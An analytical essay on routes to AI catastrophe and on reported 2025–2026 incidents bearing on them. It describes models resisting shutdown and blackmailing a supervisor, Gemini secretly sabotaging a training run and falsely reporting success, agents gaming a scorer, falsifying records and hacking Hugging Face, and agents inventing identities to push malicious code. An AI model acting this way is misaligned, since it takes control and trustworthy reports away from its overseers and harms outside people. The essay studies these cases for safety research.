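In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to sudden catastrophes. Ord, for example, wrote that an existential catastrophe is by its nature a single decisive moment. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it passes a critical threshold. People usually discuss these smaller harms under AI ethics, and few of them seem existential by themselves.

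Her main scenario combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Suppose AI-made forgeries lead people to stop believing the news, while automation leaves many of them poorer and cyberattacks become routine. That society would cope worse with a pandemic or a financial crisis than a healthy one, and the crisis would damage it further.

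Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society faces five serious shocks in a century, and that in good condition it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of never recovering from each. The chance that it fails to recover from at least one is about 0.5 per cent. If accumulated damage from harms that are each far from fatal raises the risk to 1 in 10 per shock, the overall chance rises to 41 per cent.

The main uncertainty is whether the damage would accumulate, because societies also repair themselves. A century is long enough to regulate an industry, rebuild a bank or learn to distrust videos. For the scenario to happen, damage must occur faster than societies can repair it. The scenario also leads more naturally to the collapse of civilisation than to extinction, and RAND's figures on how few survivors might be enough to revive the species apply here too.

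### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if the economy boomed and no AI system ever sought power. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't run without human work. Governments have seized property and committed genocide, but they have always needed people to produce things and to fight, so a regime that didn't meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. If AI can do this work, that limit may disappear.

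The process would go roughly like this:

1. At the start, people do most of the work and most of the buying. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy.
2. AI becomes cheaper and faster than people at most jobs. Firms that insist on human staff or close human oversight lose to firms that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which speeds up the change.
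3. People's share of income falls. Strikes and boycotts lose their force, because employers can replace strikers and customers have less to spend.
4. Governments raise more of their money from AI profits and less from wages, so they have less reason to keep citizens represented.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of more AI. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which makes it harder for them to organise.
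6. People can no longer command enough resources to change course.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy of 100 units pays 60 to workers, then grows to 1,000 while the workers' share falls to 6 per cent. Workers still receive 60 and can live as well as before if prices stay the same, but they are relatively disempowered because the rest of the economy has grown from 40 to 940. The disempowerment becomes absolute if companies running AI bid up the price of land and energy so much that 60 no longer buys enough food and heating. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar route, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the sequence, by making sure people's needs were met.

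Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not solve the problem, because even if every firm's systems were perfectly obedient, firms could still have to replace their staff to stay in business.

### Would people let it happen?

People can have income without working. If they owned the machines, much of the 940 would belong to them, and governments could tax the rest. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable, but expect them to lose their say in economic decisions anyway. That loss isn't inevitable. Pensioners earn no wages, but governments look after them because they vote. Norway has stayed democratic even though its government earns a great deal from oil. However, it was a democracy before it found oil, and many other oil states are not democracies. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive after a government stops depending on workers.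 But they come from countries that still need workers for almost everything else, so they test the theory only partly.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without serious resistance. In their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas historically new technologies have provoked movements, laws and refusals that changed how people used them. He argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by prompting customers to withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that superintelligence is coming could cause a sudden social upheaval before any such machine exists.

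Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their wealth to weaken political and cultural resistance. Jedlička is right that this isn't enough, because Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance might fail but don't show how strong it would be or when it would come too late. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the outcome safe. A violent conflict over AI could do great harm, and a government fighting one might rush to automate its police and army.

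Force matters even in the gradual routes. If people can't afford food in a rich economy, many of them will try to take it, and someone or something has to stop them. Human soldiers and police officers might refuse, because their own families need to eat too. For the loss of power to be permanent, machines would therefore probably have to do most of the policing and fighting as well. Extinction requires even more, because subsistence farmers don't need wages and could survive unless something took their land.

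### The routes compared

| Route | Does an AI need harmful aims of its own? | Does it need to deceive people? | Must AI be able to run without people? | What must people fail to do? | Most natural outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct extermination (RAND's cases) | Yes, or someone must give it the aim | Yes | Yes, to finish | Notice the preparations, protect survivors | Extinction |
| Takeover first | Yes | Probably | Only before it kills everyone | Resist, or regain control later | Loss of control, perhaps extinction |
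| Bad targets (Christiano) | No | No, though its results mislead them | No | Correct the targets | Loss of control |
| Influence-seeking (Christiano) | Yes | Yes, until a crisis | Not at first | Keep alternatives to AI | Sudden loss of control |
| Accumulating harms (Kasirzadeh) | No | No | No | Repair damage between shocks | Collapse of civilisation |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | Very nearly | Share the gains and keep political power | Permanent disempowerment |

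The routes that lead most directly to extinction require the most of the AI. It needs secrecy, physical power, independence from human labour and an aim that conflicts with human survival. The other routes require less of the AI but depend more on human failures, often in many countries and over decades. A route with few requirements isn't necessarily likely, because a single requirement such as "people fail to coordinate" could cover thousands of separate decisions.

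A safeguard against one route may also do nothing about another. Keeping AI away from weapons makes extermination harder but barely affects the labour market. Perfectly obedient AI would prevent a rogue takeover but could still leave most people without economic power. Keeping people in essential jobs helps against nearly all the routes, because AI would still depend on people and workers could still refuse to cooperate. However, competition between firms makes this the most expensive safeguard.

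Researchers have begun to look for warning signs that don't depend on a particular scenario. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Simpler measures exist for gradual disempowerment, such as the share of income that goes to workers and the share of tax that comes from wages. Companies and public agencies could also switch an AI system off for a week to see whether their staff can still do its work.

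## What have AI systems done that bears on the chain?

In November 2025 one could still argue that AI systems had done nothing that bears on the chain. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examined each step of the standard argument and found no AI that kept improving itself, none with strategic awareness, and no lethal misalignment that developers couldn't fix. He regarded the known faults of language models, such as making up facts and flattering users, as ordinary statistical errors.

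Much has happened since he wrote, though some of the experiments below were already public. Most of them have a mundane explanation as well as an alarming one. A model in a staged test may act out the story the researchers have written, or the prompt may push it towards bad behaviour. A result can also resemble a link in the chain without being an instance of it. For example, an AI system that ignores a shutdown notice to finish some arithmetic problems hasn't shown that it would resist shutdown in order to survive.

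### Ignoring a shutdown notice

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 fictional company emails. They revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The emails contained a motive for blackmail, material for it and a deadline, so Claude, which was trained on a great deal of fiction, may have been continuing the story. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in removing this behaviour from its models.

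Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems, without a story, and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

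Thorstad doesn't find this resistance surprising, because the models had an unfinished task and no reason to treat shutdown as more than an interruption. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

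Researchers at Google DeepMind then clarified the request by explaining how to comply, and the three models they tested stopped resisting. The models also stopped resisting when told they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing that, so the original resistance probably came more from unclear instructions than from self-preservation. An off switch that depends on careful wording may still fail in an emergency.

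The argument for existential risk requires a system that resists shutdown when its actions are leading to a catastrophe. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake in the maths test. A catastrophe would also thwart many of the goals a system might have, which would give it a reason to stop that it lacks when solving maths problems.

### Sabotage in a simulated laboratory

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a model secretly acts against the people it works for. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a fictional AI project. The team planned to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. According to the project's records, Gemini had objected that this would stop the other model from withdrawing its consent, and the project lead had overruled Gemini and restricted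 its posting rights.

Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would restart it. It secretly altered the job so that the training changed nothing, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted what it had done when the project lead asked directly about the run.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid theirs, but all ten sometimes interfered openly without permission. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never hid its interference could still have a true rate of doing so of up to about 16 per cent.

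These figures don't show how often Gemini would sabotage real work. Lynch and colleagues kept adjusting the scenario to find failures, partly by trying it on Gemini itself, and they wrote the grievance into it. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether recognizing a possible test affected its behavior.

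The experiment shows that a current model can disagree with its overseers, work out that open resistance would fail, and deceive them instead. Gemini was acting on a moral objection that many people might share, which suggests that a system can deceive its overseers without being indifferent to ethics. But a team whose project is sabotaged for moral reasons has still lost control of it.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected a code change proposed by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

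### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of July 2026 involved real companies. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. An error in the test gave some agents impossible tasks, and one of these agents set up a hidden message board to ask for help.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. They were trying to trick the program that scored their work. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private databases and code.

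The agents seem to have joined mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in credentials or computing infrastructure they could share. The investigators had AI systems do this classification and didn't have time to check it in detail.

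The incident is less surprising because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, but Hugging Face was not part of the task. The agents often acknowledged this in their written reasoning. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another called the attack malicious and refused to join. Most of the agents that had doubts continued the attack anyway. Role-playing is a poor explanation here, since the agents described the attack as outside their task and were breaking into a real company's systems.

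When these agents couldn't win by the rules, they thought beyond the game and attacked the scoring. Müller and Cannon had doubted that a machine with purely instrumental intelligence would think beyond its game. Some agents also asked whether attacking the scoring was ethical, as Müller and Cannon would expect, but asking rarely changed what they did.

The attack also bears on Karnofsky's assumption that many copies of an AI system would work together. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, yet they divided up the work, appointed coordinators and developed a way to sign messages so that others couldn't impersonate them. They also duplicated work, argued over shared tools and confidently predicted events that didn't happen. They spent days trying to defeat a check on how they had obtained their answers, but METR believes OpenAI had never switched that check on.

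The evidence for instrumental convergence is mixed. The agents sought access and resources for the sake of a test score, much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, usually after concluding that they had little chance of passing. One wrote "Sacrifice rational" while it still had a large budget left. The agents seem to have treated staying in operation as a means to an end, and some gave it up to help other agents.

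Agents also falsified some records of their own actions. METR found small tests of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. That is better than a plot against their overseers, but people would have been reading the same falsified records.

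Early on 12 July, most of the important agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators don't know. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, so people could still end the attack. But Greenblatt says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that their intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. An investigator writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last.

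The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. The main model was internal, so the findings may not apply to the products OpenAI sells.

### Anthropic's two explanations

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributed the break-ins mostly to the test set-up. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

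The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company's systems were real, and never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used login details from one of them to get further into a security company. It had written early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
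- An internal research model attacked one organisation but stopped when it realised that its target was real.

If the models sincerely believed that nothing was real, the incidents are weak evidence about their aims. In September, however, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what they had believed. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise it as real.

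Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness combined with "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. This bias makes a model's stated reasons less useful to its overseers. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the incident as a simulation.

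The September review also found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, cooperation between agents or attempts to avoid oversight in any of the four. Anthropic was judging its own products both times, which is a reason to wait for the independent investigation that METR has agreed to carry out.

### Invented identities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar problem on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs.

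In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a real volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it can't yet say how far they believed the exercise was fictional. Some prompts contained an error that made the task look impossible within its limits. But in some runs agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they are much weaker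 evidence of how often this happens than 19 separate cases would be.

Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four incidents it reviewed, but the same model hid what it was doing at AISI. According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 cases of agents from leading AI companies acting against their users' wishes, escaping from test environments or fabricating results.

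### Bad means or bad ends?

In all these real hacking incidents, the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks. Nobody found one using its task as cover for another goal. The incidents therefore show systems using forbidden methods to complete assigned tasks, but the most frightening version of the argument depends on systems pursuing goals that nobody gave them.

How much this matters depends on which proponent's argument is being considered. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange preferences, and the incidents are little evidence of that. Carlsmith's premise is only that systems will seek power in unintended ways, which an agent does on a very small scale when it steals credentials to pass a test. The systems' aims also didn't need to be strange to cause harm.

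But when people assign a system its goal, they have a way to stop it, by ending the task or making its limits clear. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it was not authorised to. A system with lasting aims of its own would have less reason to respond to such clues.

### Novices in a laboratory

A system with the goal of harming people would also need the means, and the usual example is a biological weapon. In a trial from June to August 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory skills involved. They randomly assigned 153 participants to use the internet with or without language models. The participants then attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material.

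Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When growing cells, for example, 69 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, but chance could explain even that difference. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The uncertainty range was 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

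This is better evidence than a model's score on a biology exam, because the participants had to do the work by hand. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't measure how much AI might help trained biologists, and AI companies have since released much more capable models.

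### Which links have evidence?

In the table, "evidence" means that AI systems have done what the link describes. "Analogue" means that they have done something similar in a staged test or with much less at stake.

| Link | Closest observation | Main reason for doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems plan and act towards goals | Hundreds of agents kept up an attack for days | Little | Evidence |
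| They pursue aims that nobody intended | Gemini's sabotage, agents cheating on their score | Staged grievance, or an assigned goal | Analogue |
| They seek access and resources as a means | Stolen credentials at Hugging Face | OpenAI had told them to hack something | Evidence on a small scale |
| They resist being switched off | The maths test and the blackmail story | Unclear instructions, staging | Analogue |
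| They deceive the people overseeing them | Gemini's false report, invented identities at AISI | Staging, or deception in service of a task | Analogue |
| They gain the means to kill on a large scale | The biology trial | Older models, few finishers | None |
| They defeat people's attempts to correct them | Hugging Face locked the agents out | The outcome was the opposite | None |
| People lose control permanently | Nothing | | None |

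The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, judged that current systems were not yet good enough at four things to cause a loss of control. The July incidents included examples of three of them: long-term planning, hiding actions and gaining access to real systems. But a takeover would need far more planning than a few days of hacking, and many of the attempts to hide were clumsy. There is little evidence of the fourth, resistance to shutdown, beyond experiments in which clearer instructions largely eliminated it. The report's overall judgement therefore still looks right, but the margin of safety is smaller than it seemed in February.

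El Louadi's review was right that nobody had seen lethal misalignment, and nobody has seen it since. He also thought that excessive deference to users counted against the predicted drive for resources and power. That argument now looks weaker, because systems that flatter users can evidently also ignore the limits of a task. The agents at OpenAI understood their situation well enough to recognise those limits and organise to get around them.

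El Louadi's claim about self-improvement is partly out of date. He wrote that people controlled every stage of AI research, whereas Anthropic now says that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's. But no one has shown that the feedback sustains itself. El Louadi also argued that research was running into diminishing returns, because annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. Annual gains are a poor measure of progress because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent. A system that improves from 90 to 95 has halved its errors, while one that improves from 50 to 66 has removed only about a third.

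He relies heavily on the fact that no intelligence explosion has occurred in the 60 years since Good predicted one. But for nearly all of that time, no machine could do any AI research, so both sides would have expected no explosion, and only the last few years are a test of the idea.

El Louadi's most optimistic claim was that standard methods were making serious failures much rarer. Anthropic's latest tests give this some support. In a simulated version of one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. But more capable systems can do more damage each time they fail. If a typical failure became three times as harmful, the expected damage would rise even if the failure rate fell from 80 to 30 per cent.
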